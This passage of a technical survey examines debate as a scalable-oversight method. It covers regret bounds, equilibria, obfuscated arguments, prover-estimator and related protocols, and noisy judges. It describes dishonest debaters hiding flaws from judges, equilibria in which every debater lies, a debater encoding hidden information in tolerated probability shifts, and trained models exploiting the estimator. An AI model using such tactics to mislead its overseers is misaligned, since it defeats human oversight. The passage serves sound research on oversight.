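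A weaker assumption, that hidden texts beat all others against each opposing text separately, would fit both cases. It is enough because the step that places best responses in the hidden set only compares texts against the same opposing play. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest conditioning on the opponent's action as an extension. They have not tested the algorithm on language models.

### How fast swap regret can fall without hidden structure

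In 2023, Dagan, Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich, and separately Peng and Rubinstein, found methods that need no hidden set and whose guarantees depend only weakly on *N*. According to Pollatos and Marchesi (2026), in *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games*, their bound on swap regret per round is of order

$$\frac{\log\log(NT)}{\log T}$$

The bound on swap regret grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of texts, but it falls only as the logarithm of the number of rounds rises. With 2<sup>1700</sup> texts, natural logarithms and constants set to 1, it takes about 1.4 million rounds to reach a swap regret of 0.5, 2 trillion to reach 0.25, and about 10<sup>62</sup> to reach 0.05.

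Buzaglo and colleagues report that the computing time of these methods grows with *N*. Anagnostides and colleagues describe them more favourably, as running in polynomial time for a fixed accuracy even in games with exponentially many plans. Their efficiency depends on whether the game has enough structure for a learner to avoid listing every choice.

The table compares the guarantees for 2<sup>1700</sup> texts and a target of 0.05 per round, with all constants set to 1.

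| Method | Assumption about the game | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Blum and Mansour, one learner per text | None | 2<sup>1719</sup> |
| Chen and colleagues, converting internal regret | None | 2<sup>3419</sup> |
| Dagan and colleagues; Peng and Rubinstein | None | 10<sup>62</sup> |
| Chen and colleagues, structured case | Only 10 texts ever earn more than 0.01 | 74 million |
| Buzaglo and colleagues, with both gaps repaired | 10 hidden texts always earn more than the rest | 1.3 million |

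Anagnostides and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in general for extensive-form games, in which players take turns and can respond to earlier moves. A debate with several turns is such a game if a strategy is a complete plan of replies. Let *d* measure the size of the description of a player's strategies. To guarantee a swap regret as low as some inverse power of *d*, any learner needs a number of rounds exponential in a power of *d*. This holds even if the learner has unlimited computing power and the opponent fixes all its moves in advance. However, the proof uses an opponent designed only to make learning hard, so a debater might learn faster against an opponent that is trying to win.

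No one yet knows whether developers could compute a correlated equilibrium of an extensive-form game in polynomial time without learning it through play. For some broader classes of games, Anagnostides and colleagues show that computing one is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, at least if the answer must be a list of polynomially many outcomes with an error below some inverse power of *d*.

Anagnostides and colleagues use an imitation game as their basic example. Two players each pick a point in a *d*-dimensional cube. The first wants to match the second, and the second wants to match *f*(*x*), where *x* is the first player's point and *f* is a known function. In a Nash equilibrium, *x* must equal *f*(*x*), so finding one means finding a fixed point of *f*, a problem with no known efficient solution. A correlated equilibrium is less restrictive, because it may spread play over many points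 as long as each is an average of the values of *f* at points in the set. Anagnostides and colleagues run copies of the problem at several scales at once and show that any such set of limited size still yields an approximate fixed point.

They extend the result to games whose payoffs are linear in each player's strategy when the others stay fixed. At the same level of accuracy, the extension depends on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. OpenAI recently claimed a proof, but Anagnostides and colleagues will not treat the conjecture as established until human experts verify it. None of this contradicts the guarantee for hidden games, because that guarantee depends on extra structure.

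### A weaker target

Some researchers therefore limit which replacements count. Linear swap regret compares what a player earned with what they would have earned by applying a single linear transformation, possibly with a constant shift, to every strategy they played. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) gives a method whose linear swap regret is of order *d*√*T*, and proves that no method can improve on this order in general once *T* is large. The previous efficient method had a bound of order *d*<sup>4</sup>√*T*. The new method first reshapes the strategy set, which may itself be slow.

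Pollatos and Marchesi improve the dependence on *T* when all players use the same learning rule. Linear swap regret then grows only with log *T* in extensive-form games where players remember everything they have seen and done. For games small enough to list every choice, they cite a 2026 result by Mai that bounds full swap regret by an amount that does not grow with *T* but grows polynomially with the number of choices.

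An example in their paper shows what linear replacements add. A student has a private type, good or bad, and sends one of two signals to a professor, who accepts the student if and only if the signal is the one the mediator recommends to a good student. A bad student who can only react to their own recommendation cannot gain by disobeying it. But if they can ask what the mediator would have recommended to a good student, they can copy that signal and be accepted. This deviation is a linear replacement. The equivalent in debate would be a debater with a false answer who finds out which argument it would have made for a true one and uses it.

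Even these guarantees are far from practical for debates with turns. In the earlier example, a debater makes one 10-bit reply to one 10-bit statement. A strategy specifies the probability of each of 1,024 replies to each of 1,024 statements, so *d* is about a million. With constants set to 1, the bound of order *d*√*T* guarantees a linear swap regret of 0.05 per round after about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> rounds. Pollatos and Marchesi's bound grows more slowly with *T* but includes the fourth power of the number of statement-and-reply pairs, so it requires more than 10<sup>27</sup> rounds.

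## Checking whether equilibrium play is honest

Low-regret debaters can settle on a dishonest equilibrium, but developers can change the game by changing its rules, such as what each debater must disclose and how its reward depends on the other's statements. Since 2018, theorists have looked for rules under which the true answer wins at equilibrium. They usually assume that a human can reliably answer simple questions, then ask how much harder a question the debate can settle.

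### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, like the unaided human in Chen and colleagues' model, and let the debaters compute anything. If the debate has polynomially many turns, optimal play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. A judge who only checks a single AI's proposed solutions can settle the questions in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

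One of their examples is counting the prime numbers up to 2<sup>100</sup>. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 100 splits only one number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge does some addition and one primality test, whereas checking every number would take about 10<sup>30</sup> tests. If Alice's original total is correct, she can give correct counts at every split, and Bob has no winning reply.

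But to win against a false total, Bob must know which half-count is wrong, so he has to count the primes himself. Real debaters can't do that because they don't have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy, and hoped that in every Nash equilibrium of real debates, both sides would tell the truth as convincingly as they could.

### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that dishonest debaters could exploit an honest opponent's limits. The debaters and judges were people, but the clearest example of the problem involves a large composite number.

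Suppose *x* is the product of two secret 1,024-bit primes, and Alice claims that *x* is prime. Bob can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that a number is composite without finding its factors, so both debaters know that Alice is wrong. Alice splits the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob must choose a range to dispute. If he could reliably choose one that contains a factor, he could repeat the process and factor *x*, but factoring numbers of this size is infeasible. The smaller prime is below 2<sup>1024</sup>, so isolating it can take 1,024 splits, and if Bob guesses each time, he succeeds with probability 1 in 2<sup>1024</sup>. If he ever chooses a range without a factor, the debate ends at a number that isn't a factor, and the judge rules for Alice.

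Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular trick would defeat debate. An honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so Bob's failure to find a factor means little. But they found no such defence for the physics questions in their experiments, such as those about icebergs and a train on a circular track. A debater with a false answer can keep adding subclaims that are each probably true if the answer is right, but only about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. With enough subclaims, some will be false, and the debater can use the false ones to support the answer without knowing which they are.

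The judge sees almost the same thing when a long argument is honest. One debater defends each step, and the other insists that there is an error somewhere. If one of 1,000 steps is false, the judge must check 950 to have a 95% chance of finding it. In the three-argument game, this difficulty could push *q* below one half, and both debaters would then learn to obfuscate.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate between limited debaters can support two kinds of argument: those short enough to check for flaws, and those that fail only if they contain many flaws. Researchers have since designed protocols for each kind.

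### Writing out the full argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, protect the honest debater by making the whole argument visible. In their simplest efficient protocol, the debaters argue about the result of a long computation, some of whose steps are human judgements:

1. Alice writes out every step.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
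3. The judge checks only that step.

An honest Bob can find an error by redoing the work, because each step depends only on earlier steps that Alice has already written down. This takes him little more computation than solving the problem honestly, which is how the protocol protects the weaker side. An honest Alice also wins, because Bob has no wrong step to point to. In the composite-number example, Alice can no longer hide a factor inside a range. She would have to write out a test of every candidate to argue by search that no factor exists, and there are far too many candidates.

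Human judgements vary, so another version of the protocol has Alice state probabilities. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice excludes one study and predicts that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes her prediction, the judge asks raters about that study alone, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

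The number of ratings doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it grows with the square of *K*, a limit on how strongly small shifts in human judgement affect the conclusion. Even with *K* = 1, when the conclusion's probability shifts by no more than the judgements do, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step.

The drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that Alice has to write the complete argument in steps that a human could check. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI may reach its answer by a short computation whose human-checkable version is too long for it to produce.

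### Betting on the opponent's errors

Prover-estimator debate avoids writing everything out by following a single path through the argument, as the 2018 proposal did. Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the answer is yes. At each level of the argument, they then do the following:

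1. Alice bets that Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. A random draw from Bob's probabilities fixes an answer for each subclaim, and these together imply an answer to the current claim.
4. Alice wins or loses in proportion to the difference between that implied answer and Bob's earlier probability. Bob receives the opposite amount.
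5. Alice chooses a subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

At the bottom level, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

Suppose Alice again claims that the composite number *x* is prime, and splits the possible factors into ten ranges that are equally likely to contain the smaller prime factor. Bob gives each range a 90% chance of being empty. If Alice bets that this is too low for some range, she gains 0.1 when it is empty and loses 0.9 when it isn't. On average she gains 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. She could come out ahead on average only by knowing where the factor is, so she no longer benefits from a flaw that neither debater can find.

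Bob must give probabilities for combinations of subclaims because the subclaims are connected. If he treated the ten ranges as independent, he would be giving a 35% chance that all ten were empty. This would contradict his certainty that *x* has a factor, and Alice could profit from the contradiction by betting against him. He should say that exactly one range contains the smaller prime and that each range is equally likely to contain it.

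Honest provers also need protection. Bob could raise a slight doubt about each of many true subclaims, so that no single bet earns Alice much but the doubts together defeat her conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest argument to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable at a given step if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *δ*,

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \;\le\; \rho\,\delta$$

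This must hold for every *δ* above zero and for any correlation between the errors. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, *ρ* is 10, because ten subclaims that each have a 10% chance of being wrong can be correlated so that exactly one is wrong every time.

The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because that version defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others). The corrected version of July 2026 uses marginal probabilities (each subclaim's overall chance of being true). In the example, the last range has a 90% marginal chance of being empty, but no chance if the other nine are empty. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined the paper as authors.

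The stakes grow by a factor of *ρ* at each level. With *ρ* = 4 and a depth of three, Alice's initial reward is at most 1/256, and the stakes rise through 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 to 1 at the bottom. If Bob misstates the probability of a true claim, stability means he must either contradict himself at the next level or make an error at least a quarter as large about some subclaim. An honest Alice picks the subclaim with the largest error at each level, and the higher stakes compensate for the error's smaller size. If Bob denies a true answer completely, he saves 1/256 at the start but loses at least 1/64 later.

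### What the Stackelberg theorem guarantees

Theorem 6.2 concerns approximate Stackelberg equilibria in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob replies. In every such equilibrium,

$$\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}] \;>\; 1-5\varepsilon$$

for questions drawn from the training distribution. The theorem assumes that some available strategy for Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and that her decomposition is stable. Each condition may fail on a fraction of at most *ε*/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> of questions, where *d* is the depth. Neither player may be able to gain as much as that same number by changing strategy.

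These requirements are strict. With *ε* = 1%, *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, the theorem guarantees correct answers on more than 95% of questions only if each condition fails on at most one question in 25,600 and training comes within about 0.00004 of equilibrium. For comparison, the last bet alone can be worth up to 1.

The proof must also show that Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to a low reward without vastly more computing power than she has. It constructs him as follows:

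1. Fix Alice's strategy, and start with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely.
2. Look for a test, built from Alice's own strategy, that can distinguish Bob's random answers from the correct ones.
3. If a test succeeds, adjust Bob's probabilities to make it less successful, and look again.

These adjustments are steps of online gradient descent, a low-regret method that moves each time in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. Its regret bound limits how many adjustments are needed before no test succeeds by more than a small margin. Alice's bets are tests of this kind, so she can then earn little from them. In effect, the proof builds Bob from the results of repeatedly playing Alice against herself.

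Bob must move second because the construction makes him hard to beat for one particular Alice, and if she changes her strategy, a new test may expose him. Nobody can run the construction, because each adjustment uses the correct answers. It proves that a suitable Bob exists, so training has to find him some other way. He may also be large. For ten subclaims per level and the 95% guarantee above, the bound allows about 300 trillion adjustments at each level, and each extra subclaim doubles this number.

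Bob can defeat a dishonest Alice whether or not her argument is stable. But the protocol also rejects a true answer if the only available argument for it is unstable. Mathematical proofs are a likely example, since one wrong line can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

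### Making honesty the best strategy on every question

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, all four of whom had worked on the corrected paper, published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can either object that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors or pick a subclaim at random, in which case the debate continues on that subclaim. A human checks the answer at the bottom level.

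They give the example of a claim that is true if a majority of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them meet both conditions. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob chooses one of the 66 at random, he picks one she is wrong about with probability at least 17/66, or slightly more than 1/4.

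If Alice defends each paper with a similar argument, and the debate continues to a depth of three, Bob must hit a false subclaim three times in a row. His chance is at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64. To catch a lie at least once with 99% probability, the debaters must repeat the debate *n* times, where

$$1-\left(\frac{63}{64}\right)^n \ge 0.99, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln (63/64)} \approx 292$$

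So about 290 repetitions are enough, although the full argument would have 99<sup>3</sup>, or about 970,000, claims at the bottom level.

If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single error overturns the majority. Bob's chance of finding it falls to 1 in 50 at each level and 1 in 125,000 at depth three, so detecting it with 99% probability would take about 575,000 repetitions. Under the rules, Alice therefore loses if Bob objects that the claim is too sensitive. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable, because an argument that rests on many uncertain human judgements should not fail if just one of them is wrong.

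They measure sensitivity with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each subclaim a weight *t*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 0, and *ρ* is the smallest total weight that satisfies the condition below:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{where} \quad \sum_{i\in S} t_i \ge 1 \;\text{ for every set } S \text{ of errors that would overturn the conclusion}$$

With 66 supporting papers, it takes 17 errors to overturn the majority. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough, so *ρ* is about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, each needs a weight of 1, so *ρ* is 50. Bob chooses subclaims with probability proportional to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form one of the sets *S*, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/*ρ* at each level. The probability that he does so at all *d* levels is at least *ρ*<sup>−*d*</sup>.

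Bob only has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, not know which of them is false. In the composite-number example, a factor in any of the ten ranges would overturn Alice's claim, so *ρ* is 10. If the rules limit *ρ* to 4, Bob objects and wins without finding the factor.

Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is exactly true for Alice. If she can find an argument within the sensitivity limit and answer its subclaims, she wins every debate by being honest, whatever Bob does. It is only approximately true for Bob, because if he knew which subclaim was false, he would do better to choose it than to choose at random. But after 290 repetitions, honest play catches 99% of lies, so no other strategy can raise that rate by more than one percentage point.

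This guarantee applies to each question, while Theorem 6.2 allows errors on a small share of questions. Both depend on reliable human judgement at the bottom level. If the human wrongly rejected 1% of true answers, an honest Alice would pass all 290 repetitions only about 5% of the time.

### Why no similar protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. They treat human judgement as a black box, which means that a protocol can ask for judgements but can't examine how the human reaches them. Suppose every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, and the bottom-level questions are all different. To be right with probability at least 1 − *ε* whether the claim is true or false, a checker needs at least

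$$m \;\ge\; (1-2\varepsilon)\,\rho^{d}$$

judgements. With *ρ* = 4, *d* = 3 and *ε* = 1%, this is 63. The protocol's 290 repetitions are within a factor of five.

In the proof, a checker examines a true claim using *m* judgements. Changing only a certain set of bottom-level answers would make the claim false, but the checker looks at one or more of them with probability at most *m*/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>, so it would usually see no difference.

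The bound counts both the judgements the human gives and those Bob predicts for himself. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't contradict it, because the judge checks one step but Bob may have to go through every step. According to Li and colleagues, a substantially better protocol would need a further assumption about human judgement.

### An even or odd number of debaters

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) considers *n* debaters who all know the truth. They state their answers one after another, each seeing the earlier ones. If they agree, the human has to accept their answer. If they disagree, each presents evidence over a fixed number of turns, and the human then chooses the answer that seems more probable. One debater, drawn at random from those who gave the chosen answer, receives a reward of 1.

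The result depends on several conditions:

- There are only two possible answers.
- The human takes evidence at face value and ignores that the debaters selected it. Each piece adds 1 to the score of the answer it supports, with a bonus or penalty smaller than 1/*n* if that answer is true.
- The debaters care slightly whether the human is right, by an amount smaller than 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>. They may prefer the human to be right or wrong.
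- The debate is long enough for evidence to outweigh the human's initial beliefs.
- The debaters play a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every move is a best response to what will follow, even in situations that never actually arise.

Suppose the true answer is slightly easier to support and the debaters slightly prefer the human to be wrong. Sornwanee proves that the debaters all tell the truth if there is an even number of them and all lie if there is an odd number.

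When two debaters disagree, each answer has one supporter, and the truth wins because the evidence for it is better. If the first debater lies, the second can tell the truth and collect the whole reward. The first debater therefore tells the truth, the second does the same, and each has a one-half chance of the reward.

With three debaters, the majority wins. If the first two disagree, the third gets half the reward on average whichever one it joins. It slightly prefers the human to be wrong, so it sides with the lie. The second debater can anticipate this. If the first tells the truth, the second does better by lying and splitting the reward with the third than by agreeing and splitting it three ways. The first debater would therefore lose by telling the truth, so all three lie.

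Sornwanee also proves a converse. If the false answer is easier to support and the debaters prefer the human to be right, the debaters tell the truth when their number is odd and lie when it is even. The proofs show that the outcome depends only on which answer is easier to support when the number is even, and only on what the debaters prefer when it is odd.

Ordinary debate has two debaters, so in this model it favours the truth only if the truth is easier to support. That condition is close to the central claim of the 2018 proposal, and Sornwanee assumes it instead of testing it. The model does show that agreement among debaters is weak evidence of honesty, because the human sees a unanimous answer and no debate whether the debaters are honest or dishonest.

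### What each kind of equilibrium promises

| Equilibrium | What it promises about truth | What training must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant strategy, in Li and colleagues' protocol | A correct answer to every question for which Alice can find a sufficiently robust argument | Alice learns to be honest, and Bob keeps choosing subclaims by the rule |
| Stackelberg, in prover-estimator debate | Correct answers to more than 1 − 5*ε* of questions on average | Bob stays close to a best response as Alice changes |
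| Subgame-perfect, in Sornwanee's model | All debaters are right or all are wrong, depending on their number, the evidence and their preferences | Debaters learn the best reply even to moves that nobody makes |
| Correlated | Nothing beyond what the payoffs already favour | Both debaters reach low swap regret |

Correlated equilibrium promises little by itself, but low-regret learning becomes much more useful when the rules favour honesty. Take the depth-three example, and suppose that winning pays 1 and losing pays 0. An honest Alice would win every round, so if her regret per round is *r*<sub>A</sub>, she must win at least 1 − *r*<sub>A</sub> of them. That leaves Bob with at most *r*<sub>A</sub>. By following the protocol, Bob would have caught at least 1/64 of Alice's lies. If his regret is *r*<sub>B</sub>, then

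$$\frac{\text{share of rounds in which Alice lies}}{64} \;\le\; r_A + r_B$$

Any learning method with very low external regret will therefore make Alice honest in almost every round. To keep lies below 1% of rounds, the two regrets must sum to at most 0.00016.

Bob's incentives are a weak point. Once Alice is always honest, he loses every round whatever he does, so he no longer gains from the verdicts by checking properly. If he stops checking, Alice can lie without losing until he learns to check again, the kind of cycle Irving and colleagues feared. Developers could prevent this by having a fixed program choose the subclaims, since the rule for choosing them is explicit. Sornwanee's debaters have a similar problem. The first debater tells the truth because the second would punish a lie, but if nobody lies during training, the second gets no practice at punishing lies.

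To reach a Stackelberg equilibrium, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this with two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model on reading-comprehension questions. They updated the estimator in each of up to 100 iterations and the prover in every fifth. The models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play instead of becoming more truthful, even though the estimator learned directly from a stronger model's labels. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training. The models were too small for the experiment to show whether more capable debaters would fail in the same way.

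Even in an equilibrium with correct answers, debaters have some freedom in what they state. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states probabilities. The judge rejects a probability only if it is off by more than a small tolerance, which is 1/600 when *K* is 1. Alice can therefore shift many of her probabilities slightly to convey information unrelated to the question, and still win. The paper shows that the total information can grow in proportion to the number of steps. It proposes an extra check for shifts that persist over many steps, which reduces this freedom but does not remove it.

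## Counting wrong answers when the judge must be learned or makes mistakes

The protocols in the previous section assume debaters who already know how the judge decides. In training, debaters have to work that out from the verdicts. Lechner and colleagues study this learning problem and measure success by the number of wrong answers the debaters give. Each round has five steps:

1. The environment poses a question with two possible answers.
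2. One debater, the proposer, chooses an answer.
3. The proposer argues for that answer and the other debater, the responder, argues against it, in alternating turns.
4. The judge rules for one of the two answers, and both debaters see the verdict.
5. The environment records whether the proposer's answer was true but doesn't reveal it.

The debaters start with a list of possible judges and don't know which one they face. For every question, each judge on the list has exactly one answer that lets a skilled proposer win whatever the responder says. The model counts this as the true answer, so it leaves out judges who accept a false answer because nobody can refute the argument for it. Lechner and colleagues criticise the matrix model for assuming that the equilibrium answer is correct, but their own definition of truth makes a similar assumption.

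### Why regret limits the number of wrong answers

Suppose the debaters play *T* rounds and the proposer gives *M* wrong answers. The proposer loses *L*<sub>P</sub> rounds and the responder loses *L*<sub>R</sub>. In *U* rounds, the proposer gives the true answer and supports it with arguments that no reply could beat. Lechner and colleagues call these rounds irrefutable.

If the proposer knew the judge, it would never lose, so its regret is *L*<sub>P</sub>. The responder cannot avoid losing the irrefutable rounds, so its regret is *L*<sub>R</sub> − *U*. This differs from external regret, which compares a debater with the best fixed text rather than with someone who knows the judge.

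The number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two regrets. The proposer's answer is true in every irrefutable round, so *M* is at most *T* − *U*. Exactly one debater loses each round, so *T* = *L*<sub>P</sub> + *L*<sub>R</sub>. Together these give

$$M \;\le\; T-U \;=\; L_P+L_R-U \;=\; \underbrace{L_P}_{\text{proposer's regret}}+\underbrace{(L_R-U)}_{\text{responder's regret}}$$

For example, suppose the proposer loses 30 of 1,000 rounds, and 950 rounds are irrefutable. The responder loses the other 970 rounds, so its regret is 970 − 950 = 20, and the proposer gives at most 50 wrong answers. A developer could read the wins and losses from the training record, but would have to know the judge completely to count the irrefutable rounds.

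### Losing as little as possible is a poor objective

The responder cannot choose between strategies by minimising the number of rounds it loses in the worst case, although this is a natural objective because debaters usually earn their reward by winning. In the worst case, the proposer knows the truth and argues irrefutably in every round, so the responder loses all *T* rounds whatever it says. Every strategy is therefore "optimal" under this objective, including one that always agrees with the proposer.

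Lechner and colleagues show the damage with a small example. The debaters repeatedly argue about the same yes-or-no question, and the proposer can use argument A or argument B. One argument is strong and the other is weak. If the proposer uses the strong one, the judge rules for the true answer. If the proposer uses the weak one, the judge believes whatever the responder says. There are four possible judges, one for each combination of true answer and strong argument. The table shows the judge's verdicts when the true answer is yes and A is the strong argument.

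| | Responder says yes | Responder says no |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposer uses A** | yes | yes |
| **Proposer uses B** | yes | no |

The proposer has four combinations of answer and argument. It picks one at random and uses it until it loses, then discards it. No other strategy has a lower worst-case loss.

If the responder always agrees, a proposer who starts with "no" and argument B wins the first round and never changes. The proposer starts this way with probability 1/4, so it gives at least *T*/4 wrong answers on average. The average is about *T*/3, because a proposer who starts with "no" and argument A loses once and then switches to "no" and argument B with probability 1/3.

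If the responder always contradicts the proposer, every combination loses except "yes" with argument A. This responder has zero regret, because it loses only when the proposer can't be refuted. Each of the three losing combinations has an even chance of coming up before the winning one, so the proposer loses 1.5 rounds on average. Lechner and colleagues use 1.5 as their upper limit on the average number of wrong answers. The exact average is 1, because one of the losing combinations pairs the right answer with a weak argument.

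| | Responder always agrees | Responder always contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Average rounds the proposer loses | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Average wrong answers in *T* rounds | about *T*/3 | 1 |

The proposer has a better win record in the case where it is wrong far more often, so a developer who tracked only the proposer's wins would prefer the useless responder.

However, the problem in this example comes from judging a strategy only by its worst case, not from rewarding debaters for winning. The responder's worst case is the same whichever strategy it uses. But once the proposer is stuck on "no" with argument B, a responder who tried "yes" would win every round. A responder with low external regret would therefore learn to contradict the proposer, even though its reward counts only wins.

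### Debaters who work together

Lechner and colleagues also consider debaters who cooperate to give as few wrong answers as possible. The responder raises objections only to help the judge reach the right conclusion. In one example, opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating ones are wrong at most once.

The example has one special question, which may come up many times, and an unlimited number of ordinary questions. On the special question, the judge announces the true answer whatever the debaters say. The true answer to every ordinary question is no, and the debaters know this. But the proposer has two arguments for that answer. Only one is irrefutable, and which one varies unpredictably between questions.

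Cooperating debaters answer no to the ordinary questions. They may get the special question wrong the first time, but afterwards they repeat the judge's verdict.

An opposed proposer must guess which argument to use on each new ordinary question, and a good responder beats the wrong guess. The proposer therefore loses half of these rounds on average, and no strategy can guarantee a regret below *T*/2. A proposer that answers the special question at random every time also has a regret of at most *T*/2, so it counts as optimal. If the environment poses the special question in every round, this proposer is wrong half the time.

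This is weak evidence against adversarial debate. The judge reveals the answer to the special question in the first round, but the proposer in the proof ignores it. A proposer who repeated the verdict would have the same worst-case regret and be wrong at most once. Ordinary training would also reward this behavior. The example shows that the worst-case standard permits a foolish strategy, but it doesn't show that opposition leads debaters to adopt one.

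The regret bound can be much higher than the actual number of wrong answers. On the ordinary questions, an opposed proposer always gives the right answer but still loses half its debates. The bound then allows up to *T*/2 wrong answers when there are none, so a high loss rate doesn't necessarily mean that the answers are wrong.

Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating agents. But they define cooperating debaters as ones that aim to give few wrong answers, and nobody in the model can observe how many of their answers are wrong. A developer would still need a reward that produces this aim, which is the problem debate was supposed to solve. The cooperative results are more useful as a measure of how much anyone could learn from a judge's verdicts.

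### How hard a judge is to learn

That measure is called the debate learning dimension, *d*. Imagine an adversary who chooses every question and every verdict, provided that at least one judge on the list would have given all the verdicts so far. Then *d* is the largest number of wrong answers that the adversary can force on cooperating debaters who play as well as possible without randomising. In symbols,

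$$d \;=\; \sup_{\mathcal{T}}\; \min_{q\in\mathcal{T}}\; \max_{h}\; m(h,q)$$

Here 𝒯 is a plan for the adversary that branches according to what the debaters say, and *q* is one path through the plan. An answer key *h* lists the true answers for a judge who has not been ruled out by the end of *q*, and *m*(*h*, *q*) is the number of the proposer's answers that disagree with *h*.

The formula has to recount old answers because the debaters never see the truth. An answer from round 3 may not be shown to be wrong until round 50, when a verdict rules out every remaining judge for whom it was right. Lechner and colleagues prove that the best deterministic debaters give at most *d* wrong answers and that no deterministic debaters can guarantee fewer. If *d* is infinite, no finite limit is possible. In the example with the special question, *d* is 1.

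### What wrong verdicts cost

So far the judge has made no mistakes. Lechner and colleagues then allow up to *k* wrong verdicts and show that these can force on the order of *k* × *d* wrong answers.

In the proof, the debaters argue about a single question and have 4*d* possible arguments. If the true answer is yes, one argument is decisive, and the judge rules yes whenever either debater uses it. If the true answer is no, no argument is decisive, and the judge always rules no.

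When *d* = 10, there are 40 arguments. Cooperating debaters can test two per round and finish in 20 rounds. If they alternate between yes and no during the search, they give ten wrong answers, whether the correct answer is yes or no, and none afterwards.

Now suppose the judge wrongly rules no the first ten times a debater uses the decisive argument. The debaters must try every argument 11 times to be sure, which takes 220 rounds. If yes and no are equally likely at the start, and the debaters answer no until the judge rules yes, they give about 58 wrong answers on average, compared with about 5 if the judge makes no mistakes. No strategy averages fewer than 55 against this judge.

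The proof by Lechner and colleagues puts the minimum at *kd* − 1/4, or almost 100 here. That is too high, because the proof treats "yes" and "no" as equally likely throughout the search, whereas a long run of "no" verdicts makes another "no" more likely. The correct minimum is about *kd*/2, which still grows in proportion to *kd*.

They also give a strategy that keeps the expected number of wrong answers to at most 16*kd* for any list of judges:

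1. Run 4*k* copies of the best deterministic learner.
2. Give the answer that most copies favour.
3. Pick one copy at random, use its arguments, and show the verdict only to that copy.

At most *k* of the 4*k* copies ever receive a wrong verdict. When the majority answer is wrong, at least 2*k* copies give it, and at least *k* of those are uncorrupted, meaning they have received only correct verdicts. The randomly chosen copy is therefore both uncorrupted and wrong with probability at least 1/4. Each copy can be wrong at most *d* times in rounds where it is chosen and still uncorrupted, so this happens at most 4*kd* times across all copies. The expected number of wrong majority answers is therefore at most four times that, or 16*kd*.

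Errors do much less harm in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each prediction. There, the Littlestone dimension *L* plays the role of *d*. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, proved that with *k* wrong labels the best possible expected number of mistakes is

$$k+\Theta\big(\sqrt{kL}+L\big)$$

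where Θ hides constant factors. The table sets both dimensions to 10 and the hidden constants to 1.

| Wrong labels or verdicts | Online learning | Debate, hardest judges: minimum | Debate: 16*kd* limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 55 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 142 | 505 | 16,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,110 | 5,005 | 160,000 |

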